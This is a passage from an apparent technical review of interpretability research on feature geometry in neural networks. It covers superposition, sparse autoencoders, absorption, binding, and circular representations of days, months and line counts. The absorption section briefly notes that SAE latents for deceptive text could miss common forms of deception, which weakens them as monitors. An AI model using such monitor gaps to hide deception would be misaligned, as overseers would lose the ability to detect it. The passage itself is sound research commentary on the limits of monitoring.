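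The trained word networks behaved similarly. Estimates for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages and close to 0 when each word was the only one active. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the estimate. The estimate for "Christmas" was only 0.2 on its own, and much of the rest came from words such as "December". The estimate for "mbar", a unit of air pressure, was better in context in every test passage, with help from words such as "barometric".

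A network could also make the opposite mistake and detect "Beatles" in a passage that contains the words that usually appear with it but not the word itself. The ReLU and a negative bias suppress such false positives, so both kinds of superposition can operate on a single feature. However, the bias also lowers the estimate when the word appears in an unexpected context. An input with one active feature is among the hardest cases for networks trained on correlated features, although it is the easiest for those trained on independent features.

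Linear probes fitted to such a layer have a related problem, because a probe for "Christmas" could score well mainly by detecting December. A word can also have a sensible location in activation space without being represented accurately. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with R² below 0.3, whose presence the network could not reliably detect, fell into meaningful clusters with related words.

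### Where circles come from

Researchers have found circles of months and days in language models as well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes from the statistics of text. They start from word embeddings, whose dot products approximate how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. Their main assumption is that, for two months, this excess depends only on the interval between them. The table of excesses then stays the same if every month moves forward by one, and a standard result says that the eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. The embedding of month number j is therefore

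(a₁cos(2πj/12), a₁sin(2πj/12), a₂cos(4πj/12), a₂sin(4πj/12), …).

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the next two go round twice as fast and add ripples to it. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, which fits the Wikipedia data well, the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink as the frequency rises, so the circle dominates. Because years do not wrap around, the same approach gives an open, rippled curve for them.

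Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the coordinates better than their absolute scale. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the symmetry between years breaks down.

They also erased all information about how often months occur near one another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is also a verb). The missing information came from the many other words associated with a season, such as "ski" and "beach". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not. The circle therefore comes from many correlated words together and doesn't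 depend on any one set of pairs.

Some circles do not come from correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Particular numbers or cities did not occur together more often than others in either dataset, yet the first network arranged its numbers in circles and the second arranged its cities like a map.

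To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. Presence-coding features form shapes only if the data are correlated and space is limited, whereas value-coding features form them because the task requires the quantity. Removing the value-coding directions cut accuracy from 98% to 22% on the map task and from 100% to 3% on addition. Keeping only those directions, and replacing over 90% of the dimensions with their averages, left accuracy at 93% on the map task and 94% on addition.

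Value-coding features are about as dense as a feature can be, since every city has a longitude. They also need few dimensions, because latitude and longitude take up two whether there are ten cities or a thousand.

This distinction may not cover every case. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes models that learned a geometric arrangement while memorising isolated facts with no statistical redundancy. Storing each association separately would have been just as compact, and easier to find, so neither correlations nor the pressure to compress seems to explain the result.

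### Finding groups of overlapping features

If some overlap between features reflects relations between concepts and some results only from packing, an interpreter would want to distinguish the two. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call the first structural interference and the second incidental interference. Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. A list of the five directions doesn't show this grouping.

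Ivanov and colleagues recover it from the matrix F = WWᵀ, which does not change when one relabels the features. In the example, F stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector along the coin axis by 2, so these two eigenspaces separate the games. A feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by its eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair, as before. They prove that if the dimensionalities add up to the full width m, every feature lies in a single eigenspace and interferes only with features in that eigenspace. The sum was close to m in all 3,200 of their toy networks, but they have not checked whether this holds in language models.

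The method finds groups of features better than it explains them. F depends only on the weights, and networks trained on independent features also form triangles and opposite pairs, even though those groups don't reflect any correlation between the features. Two opposite pairs of equal length share an eigenvalue, so F alone puts all four features in one eigenspace. Deciding whether an overlap reflects structure in the data requires knowing which features occur together.

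### From word counts to language models

The main reservation about this view is that an autoencoder trained on word counts differs from a language model. The autoencoder is trained only to reproduce a list of words, with errors averaged over typical passages, so guessing "Christmas" from "December" is a good strategy. A language model may have to answer whether a particular letter mentions Christmas, and the same guess could make its answer wrong. A language model can also attend to earlier tokens instead of relying on one compressed summary.

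Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the original task, so the match with Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence. That match is between shapes, and doesn't show whether interference helps the model read its features. Gemma's circle also reflects more than fixed word statistics, because it becomes cleaner from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

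Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, come closer to measuring interference in a language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the 160-million-parameter model Pythia. For each pair of latents, they calculated an effective interference by multiplying the overlap of the two directions by the average product of the latents' values, so that overlap counts only when both are active. During training, the total overlap between directions rose, while effective interference fell from its peak. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions, the usual design, pairs that were often strongly active together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions.

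In these SAEs, positive and negative interactions between latents together made up 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. Positive interactions outweighed negative ones by 15–25% of the total. The average overlap behind this difference can be very small, because 40 active latents form 780 pairs. If all 40 latents had the same value, an average overlap of 0.0064 would produce a net share of 20%. Costa and Tolooshams caution that a positive interaction makes the reconstruction longer, but not necessarily more accurate. And since their latents are learned, the alignment may come partly from how an SAE divides up the activations rather than from how Pythia arranges its features.

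## The view that representations combine independent factors

Many properties are largely independent, unlike "Christmas" and "December", which predict one another. For example, knowing that an object is red barely helps to predict whether it is square. A network can exploit this independence by representing colour and shape separately and combining them for each object. This code is compact and generalises well, but it fits badly with the assumption of sparse activity, because every object has some colour and some shape.

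### Composition and superposition

People call a representation "distributed" when several neurons together represent each object. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term covers two strategies. Composition represents an object by features it shares with other objects, such as "red" and "square". Superposition gives things overlapping patterns of activity even if they have nothing in common.

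Olah illustrates the difference with four toy codes for coloured shapes, taken from Thorpe (1989), in which each neuron is either on or off. The table shows them for ten colours and ten shapes, with all 100 combinations equally common.

| Code | What a neuron responds to | Neurons needed | Neurons active per object | Share of objects that activate a given neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One coloured shape | 100 | 1 | 1% |
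| Compositional | One colour or one shape | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Semi-distributed | Several colours or several shapes | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Highly distributed | An arbitrary set of coloured shapes | 7 | About 3.5 | About 50% |

The semi-distributed code represents each colour by a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, which is enough for ten colours, and another five neurons do the same for shapes. The highly distributed code gives each coloured shape its own pattern, and seven neurons can form 128 patterns.

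The local code is the easiest to compute with, because a neuron in the next layer can respond to any chosen set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but neither black triangles nor white circles. However, what that neuron learns about red squares does not generalize to red circles. In the compositional code, a weight on "red" applies to every red object, including combinations that never appeared in training. But a linear readout of this code cannot select every possible set. To select the set above, black circles and white triangles would both have to score above some threshold, and black triangles and white circles below it. This is impossible because the two pairs have the same total score, since each contains one black object, one white object, one circle and one triangle.

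The highly distributed code uses the fewest neurons and is the hardest to read. A linear readout can't pick out most colours or shapes from it, and the code has no sensible pattern for something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

Olah concludes that composition and superposition compete for the same resource. A layer of m on/off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can represent up to 2^m different items. Mixtures of the two, such as the semi-distributed code, are possible because some combinations never occur. No object is both entirely red and entirely green, so the code can reuse the patterns that such objects would need.

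### Why composition makes features dense

If every object has exactly one colour, the activation probabilities of the colour features add up to 1. With four colours, at least one must be active on 25% of objects or more. A finer list of colours lowers each colour's activation probability p, but not the number of active features k, because every object still activates one feature per factor. For example, 50 factors with 20 equally common values each give 1,000 features with p = 0.05, and exactly 50 of them are active on every input.

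How far this applies to text depends on how many factors always have a value. Most tokens have no colour, but every token has a position and a topic. Tokens also usually have a preceding token, and almost every English word has a first letter.

This kind of density does less harm than the same k would with independent features. As in the earlier example of rock, paper, scissors and a coin, the values of one factor can share dimensions because they exclude one another, and different factors don't interfere if each has its own orthogonal subspace. But this limits the number of factors. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 2,048 two-dimensional factors in orthogonal subspaces, however rarely each value occurs.

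### Five factors in ten dimensions

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether networks learn such an arrangement. They generated training sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the researchers replaced each combination of five with a single arbitrary token. The transformer's input contained only these 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that each stood for five symbols.

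To predict the next token well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. Suppose two hidden coins show heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. If they are independent given the observations, the probability that both show heads is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and two numbers determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. Without independence, this takes three numbers, because the fourth probability follows from the other three.

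The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief (a probability for every combination of states) varies in 242 dimensions. The three probabilities for a single factor vary in only two dimensions, so separate beliefs about the five factors need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. In the experiment, three of the factors were ordinary three-state processes, and the other two were more general processes with a three-dimensional hidden state, which also need two dimensions each.

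The trained network came close to the factored prediction. Shai and colleagues found that 95% of the variance in its activations lay in 11 dimensions, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. The main network was only 120 dimensions wide, so it couldn't have represented the joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. A linear readout also recovered the belief about each factor.

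To test whether the factors had separate subspaces, they varied the symbols of one factor at a time, holding the other four fixed, and measured how many dimensions the activations spanned. If the subspaces were orthogonal, the five counts would add up to the number of dimensions spanned by all the activations together. The counts added up to 14 and the total span was 12, so the subspaces were nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any transformer layer.

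In a second dataset, the factors were related in a chain, with each process depending on the symbols of the processes before it. The network still learned separate representations, because the beliefs about the factors remain independent once the tokens are known.

They then broke this independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the factors become correlated and ten dimensions no longer hold everything useful. At every noise level, the networks still reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens, they stayed close to ten, and with more noise they later used more dimensions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. But networks may instead learn whatever reduces the loss fastest, and beliefs about single factors probably account for most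 of the early improvement.

The networks are small and were trained on artificial data, and recurrent networks matched the prediction only partly. Still, the result is a clear case of a network storing dense features without overlap. The network always encodes some belief about each factor, so all ten dimensions are in use on every token.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that a model trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss can generalise stably to new combinations of concept values only if each embedding is a sum of directions, one per concept value, and directions for different concepts are orthogonal. The directions for "red" and "square" must be orthogonal, while those for "red" and "blue" may overlap because both are colours. The proof covers only models that already generalise in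 this way, and networks trained from scratch may not.

### Finding factors without labels

The factors in a language model aren't known in advance, so Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to find them from the activations alone. They argue that superposition depends more on whether features are mutually exclusive than on sparsity itself. In a toy test, they gave the tied ReLU autoencoder 12 dimensions for two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The autoencoder stored the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, so features overlapped only within their own group, much as in Thorpe's semi-distributed code.

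The method rotates the activation space and splits it into blocks of coordinates. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation vector and its nearest neighbour within each block. Vectors lie along a few lines, and so have close neighbours, when a block contains a single group of mutually exclusive features, but they spread out over planes when it mixes two groups. If two blocks still carry too much information about each other, the method merges them.

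In GPT-2, the resulting subspaces often had a recognisable role. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces of the same layer held the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text and the topic (licences and permissions). Huang and Hahn also ran five tests based on earlier studies of how GPT-2 does particular tasks. They swapped one subspace's activations between prompts and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (spread evenly across subspaces) to 1 (all in one). Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones. The 0.71 is for the best settings they tried, and the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests before the scores were adjusted for the subspaces' size and variance.

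The larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B was given prompts containing a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. One subspace affected whether the model answered from facts learned in training, and another affected whether it copied the false statement.

This is weaker evidence for orthogonal factors than the toy results, because the method can only return orthogonal subspaces. Each subspace also had at least 32 dimensions, so a factor with few values, such as sentiment, would share a subspace with other things. But the method doesn't require each feature to be a separate direction, so a single subspace could in principle hold a whole factor whose values lie on a curve.

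### Why SAEs learn combinations

An SAE trained on factored activations may not recover the factors. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have orthogonal directions of length 1, and a red triangle produces their sum. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct the sum with values of 1 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A single "red triangle" latent, with a direction of length 1 halfway between the two feature directions, reconstructs it with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The combined latent therefore has a lower penalty, whether the penalty depends on the sum of the values or on the number of active latents.

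Using one latent for each combination requires a larger dictionary than using one for each factor value. Three colours and three shapes take nine latents instead of six, and five factors with three values each take 243 instead of 15. Small SAEs should therefore learn factors, while large ones should learn combinations.

Direct evidence from toy models is weaker than it first seemed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a two-dimensional toy network and found latents for pairs of features instead of single ones. A commenter pointed out that the activations varied most along the diagonals, so the pairs were arguably the natural description of the data. One of the experimenters agreed that the "true" features in the first of their two datasets were not the intended ones.

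Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the directions' variance. It split the direction for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

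By a rough calculation, four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions do have common parts. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained on GPT-2 directly. However, 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may be specific to Einstein, because the common parts alone would not let a model output facts about him that don't hold for other famous German scientists.

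A small SAE can miss information that a larger one captures. When Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, many of them improved the reconstruction. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. But large SAEs contain latents that combine features, so no single size gives a complete list of basic features.

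### Absorption

Combinations cause a subtler problem when one feature implies another. For example, whenever the feature "short" is active, "starts with S" is active too. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that an SAE can then lower its loss by switching off the latent for the general feature whenever the latent for the specific one is active.

Their proof needs only two latents. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", orthogonal and of length 1. Words that start with S produce s, and "short" produces s + t. Now let δ be a number between 0 and 1, and choose these weights:

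- The general latent has encoder s − δt and decoder s.
- The specific latent has encoder t and decoder t + δs.

For an ordinary S word, the latents have values 1 and 0, and the output is s. For "short", they have values 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. But if "short" has probability p₁ and other S words have probability p₂, the expected sum of the latents' values is p₁(2 − δ) + p₂, which is lowest at δ = 1. Then the general latent does not activate on "short", and the specific latent supplies the "starts with S" direction instead. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.20, the sum falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1.

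The proof allows the specific latent's decoder to grow longer as δ increases, which keeps the latent's value artificially small. Many SAEs fix all decoder lengths at 1. The value for "short" then has to be √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the sum falls only to about 0.27, but full absorption still gives the smallest sum.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activated instead. The second latent's direction overlapped only slightly with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", but it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did. Ablating the second latent impaired the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant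 effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and wider and sparser SAEs had more. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general latent to be completely inactive. In toy models, the general latent often stayed weakly active, for instance when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one.

The more frequent feature ends up with gaps, so absorption mainly affects the denser features. Absorption also makes latents unreliable as monitors. If an SAE had a general latent for deceptive text, common kinds of deception might have their own latents and not activate the general one. A reviewer who looked only at the passages that activate the general latent most strongly would not notice these omissions.

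### Which property belongs to which object

A sum of features records which properties are present but not which object has them. A red circle next to a blue square activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a blue circle next to a red square. A local code would distinguish the two scenes. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same feature vector as a capybara perched on a duck. Language models can often tell such descriptions apart, so they must represent more than an unordered set of features.

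The network may apply a different matrix to each role. If x describes the animal on top and y the animal underneath, it could store Ax + By, which changes when the animals swap places. This is still a sum of feature directions, but each feature has one direction per role. An SAE would probably learn both directions as unrelated latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. The extra directions take up little of the network's width, but they make the interpreter's dictionary several times longer.

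Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a behaviour is sometimes not the best for steering it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each token. A probe for toxic text might detect the copy, while the next word depends mostly on the original. Removing the direction the probe found would then have little effect on the next word.

Networks could also link an object to its property by attaching the same arbitrary label to the tokens for both. Wattenberg and Viégas cite Feng and Steinhardt, who found such labels in a subspace of language models' activations. All that matters is whether two labels are similar or different, so no direction in the subspace need have a fixed meaning, and an SAE or a probe may find nothing there. Some of the frequently active latents discussed in a later section seem to have a related role, tracking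 which idea a passage is about.

A third way to solve the binding problem is to give every pair of features its own direction. A thousand features would then produce a million possible directions, many of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural. The binding problem is real, but it is not yet known how often language models solve it in each of these ways.

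### New combinations

The main advantage of composition is that it extends to new combinations, so new combinations are a good test of whether an interpretability method has found the factors. In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart, and at most two are active at once. The training data might contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

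A linear probe for feature 1 can exclude feature 2, but then its readout is f₁ − f₃. This is harmless on the training data, where features 1 and 3 never occur together, and the probe classifies without error whether f₁ is above 0.5. When they occur together with f₁ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.6, the readout is 0.2, so the probe wrongly classifies f₁ as below 0.5. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right only 62.5% of the time. Yet the activation vector determines both values, as in the colour example.

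In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with 50 to 10,000 features. They compared linear probes and SAEs with per-input sparse coding, a form of the sparse optimisation discussed earlier. Sparse coding runs a separate optimisation for each activation vector, whereas an SAE applies one fixed encoder, fitted to the training data.

Given the true feature directions, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size. With up to 500 features, it still did better than linear probes when it had to learn the directions, at 92% against 83%. With more features, it learned the directions badly and did worse than the probes. SAEs had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations at any size.

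Defenders of the sparse view can reply that such failures come from the SAE's encoder rather than from how the network stores features. In these experiments the features were sparse and linear by construction, and sparse coding with the right directions recovered them. Absorption also fits this reply, because a linear probe detected first letters better than the latents of any Gemma Scope SAE, so the information was linearly represented. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the training objective by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. With this change, general latents in a toy hierarchy stayed active alongside specific ones.

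But the encoder is only part of the problem. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with per-input sparse coding, recovery barely improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. More training data didn't help the SAEs either. The problem still seems to be how SAEs learn their dictionaries, rather than the representation itself. This reply is less convincing for binding. If a model uses arbitrary labels to match objects with properties, even perfect recovery of "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" would not reveal which shape is red.

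The results for real language models are inconclusive. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and SAEs 94.6%. But the training and test sets contain the same kinds of text, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark in natural language withholds known combinations of concepts from training.

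## The view that continuous quantities lie on curves and surfaces

Some factors, such as the day of the week, a person's age or the position in a line of text, have many values in a fixed order. A network could give every value its own orthogonal direction, but this would take up many dimensions and lose the order. It could also put all the values along one direction, but then neighbouring values would be hard to tell apart, and a straight line can't join the ends of a cycle such as the week. Many researchers now think that networks instead place the values along a curve, or on a curved surface, inside a small subspace. If so, researchers would often need to look for the whole manifold in a model's activations rather than any one direction in it.

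### Features that cannot be split

A two-dimensional pattern could simply be two ordinary features drawn on the same plot. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that rules this out. They allow a feature's value to be a short list of numbers instead of a single number. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the list so that it splits into two parts that are either

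- statistically independent of each other, or
- mutually exclusive, so that they are never active together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent features or mutually exclusive ones. Engels and colleagues treat latitude and longitude as independent, so a location counts as two features. "Breed of dog", with one axis per breed, splits into mutually exclusive features.

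A circle can't be split in either way. For any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. A straight line meets a circle in at most two places, so one can't set aside a large share of the points as a separate one-dimensional feature.

The days of the week are a borderline case because there are only seven. If each day always produced the same point, a line through Monday and Tuesday would contain two sevenths of the data, and the days would arguably count as a mixture of exclusive features. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is, using the smallest mutual information between its coordinates over all rotations and the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

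### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the groups for the days and months did too. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first corresponded to how strongly the feature was active. The full shape is therefore more like a cone.

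The search found few other interpretable features. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues could not say whether the other high-scoring groups contained multi-dimensional features that they failed to recognise, or whether such features are rare.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There are 49 prompts about days and 144 about months, one for each combination of number and starting day or month.

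| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing among days or months | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clean circles but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, as one would expect if the circles come from the statistics of text.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle on which each day has its own angle. On a prompt about Monday, they moved the circular part to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer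 depended on the angle. Positions between the days were also meaningful, with "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

### What models do with the circles

The patching experiments show that the model uses the circle to identify the day in the prompt, but they don't show how it gets from there to the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of moving step by step round the circle. To work out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

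The addition happens in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22–25, too late to have produced the sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations that holds the sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Some of the model's mistakes came from the final conversion from sum to month. For month prompts that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the sum into an addition prompt produced the correct number in 63% of cases.

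This calculation still uses circles, but they represent the sum as a number rather than as a month. The sum has a position on each of several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and these positions together identify it, much as its last digit and parity do. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using ordinary sums such as 8 + 5, and could then steer answers about months, days and hours by moving the activations around them. But they had to exaggerate the movement tenfold, so other parts of the activations probably also encode the sum.

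The strongest evidence that a circle of days affects behaviour comes from a later layer of the same model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28. They moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

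This may be because the straight line passes through activations that the model rarely produces on its own. On a circle of seven days, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is at only 22% of the circle's radius. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with differences between the resulting output probabilities. Distances along the curve had correlations with these differences of 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for ages, compared with 0.89, 0.53 and 0.36 for straight-line distances. But layer 28 comes after the model has computed the answer, so the curve there may largely reflect the output probabilities.

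### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model computing with a curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long lines usually are, and whether the next word will fit. In one example, lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The model correctly starts a new line.

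In the first step, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The output of each main head in the first layer lies roughly along a straight line, but the outputs sum to a curve, which heads in the next layer refine. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Within these dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve similar to a helix.

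In the second step, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores along a similar curve at earlier line breaks. An attention head applies learned matrices to two vectors and then takes their dot product. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, use these matrices to rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before this rotation, and the best matches are close to 1 after it. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

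A single boundary head gives an ambiguous signal. One head, for example, responds about equally whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate, which lies on a curve in two dimensions.

In the third step, the model combines the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the predicted next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

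Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the count substantially increased the model's errors only where the text had a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with a different one changed whether the model started a new line.

### Why bending the curve helps

A linear probe could predict the count with R² = 0.985, so one might ask why the model needs a curve at all. One reason is the comparison. If the count c and the width w each lay along a single direction, their dot product would be proportional to cw. It would grow with both numbers and have no peak when a particular number of characters remained. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle with N steps. If the head first rotates the count by δ steps, the dot product is

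cos(2π(c + δ − w)/N),

which is highest when exactly δ characters remain.

The other reason is resolution. To keep 150 counts well apart on a straight line, some activation vectors would have to be very long, and the model rescales its activations before each layer, which removes differences in length. A circle avoids the long vectors but crowds the counts together. With 150 counts on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are only 0.042 apart. If half of the squared length goes to a second circle, with the counts wrapped around it eight times, neighbours are 0.24 apart, nearly six times as far. The first circle gives the approximate count, and the second separates it from its neighbours.

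The drawback is that distant counts can look similar. In this example, the cosine similarity between two counts falls to about zero when they are 9 apart and rises again to 0.85 when they are 19 apart. Gurnee and colleagues observed a much fainter version of this rebound in Claude and call it ringing. Ringing is a form of interference between values of the same feature. The final step of attention exaggerates differences between scores, which prevents ringing from doing much harm.

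The count is also a dense feature, since every token has a position in its line. Gurnee and colleagues think this makes its subspace less likely to be in superposition. Six dimensions are few for 150 values, but a layer could fit only a limited number of such curves if each needed its own dimensions.

### Sums of points on curves

These examples suggest a more general version of the sparse linear view. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call it an additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept i has a manifold Mᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector is

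h = Σ gᵢ, with each gᵢ a point on Mᵢ,

where the sum runs over the few concepts that are active on the input. For an input about a Tuesday in March, for instance, h might be a point on the circle of days plus a point on the circle of months.

The linear representation hypothesis is a special case. If Mᵢ is a ray, the set of non-negative multiples of one direction wᵢ, then gᵢ = fᵢwᵢ and the sum is h = Wf. The general version keeps the assumptions that contributions add up and that few concepts are active at once. It drops only the assumption that each concept needs one dimension. Superposition still occurs when the dimensions of all the manifolds' subspaces add up to more than the width m. Bhalla and colleagues treat the general version as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

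### Do sparse autoencoders capture curves?

An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve any curves they contain. Researchers disagree about whether it does so in a form people can use. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

- In compact capture, one small group of latents rebuilds every point on the manifold. The group has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.
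- In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and are rarely active together, as when each day of the week has its own latent.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

The limit on the group's size is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs. Their latents can't be negative, so reconstructing a circle centred on the origin takes at least three of them rather than two.

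Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known manifolds. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in 128 dimensions, and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on sparse sums of points from these manifolds. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active per input. SAEs with fewer active latents used the same latents for unrelated manifolds and shattered each manifold, while those with more moved toward dilution.

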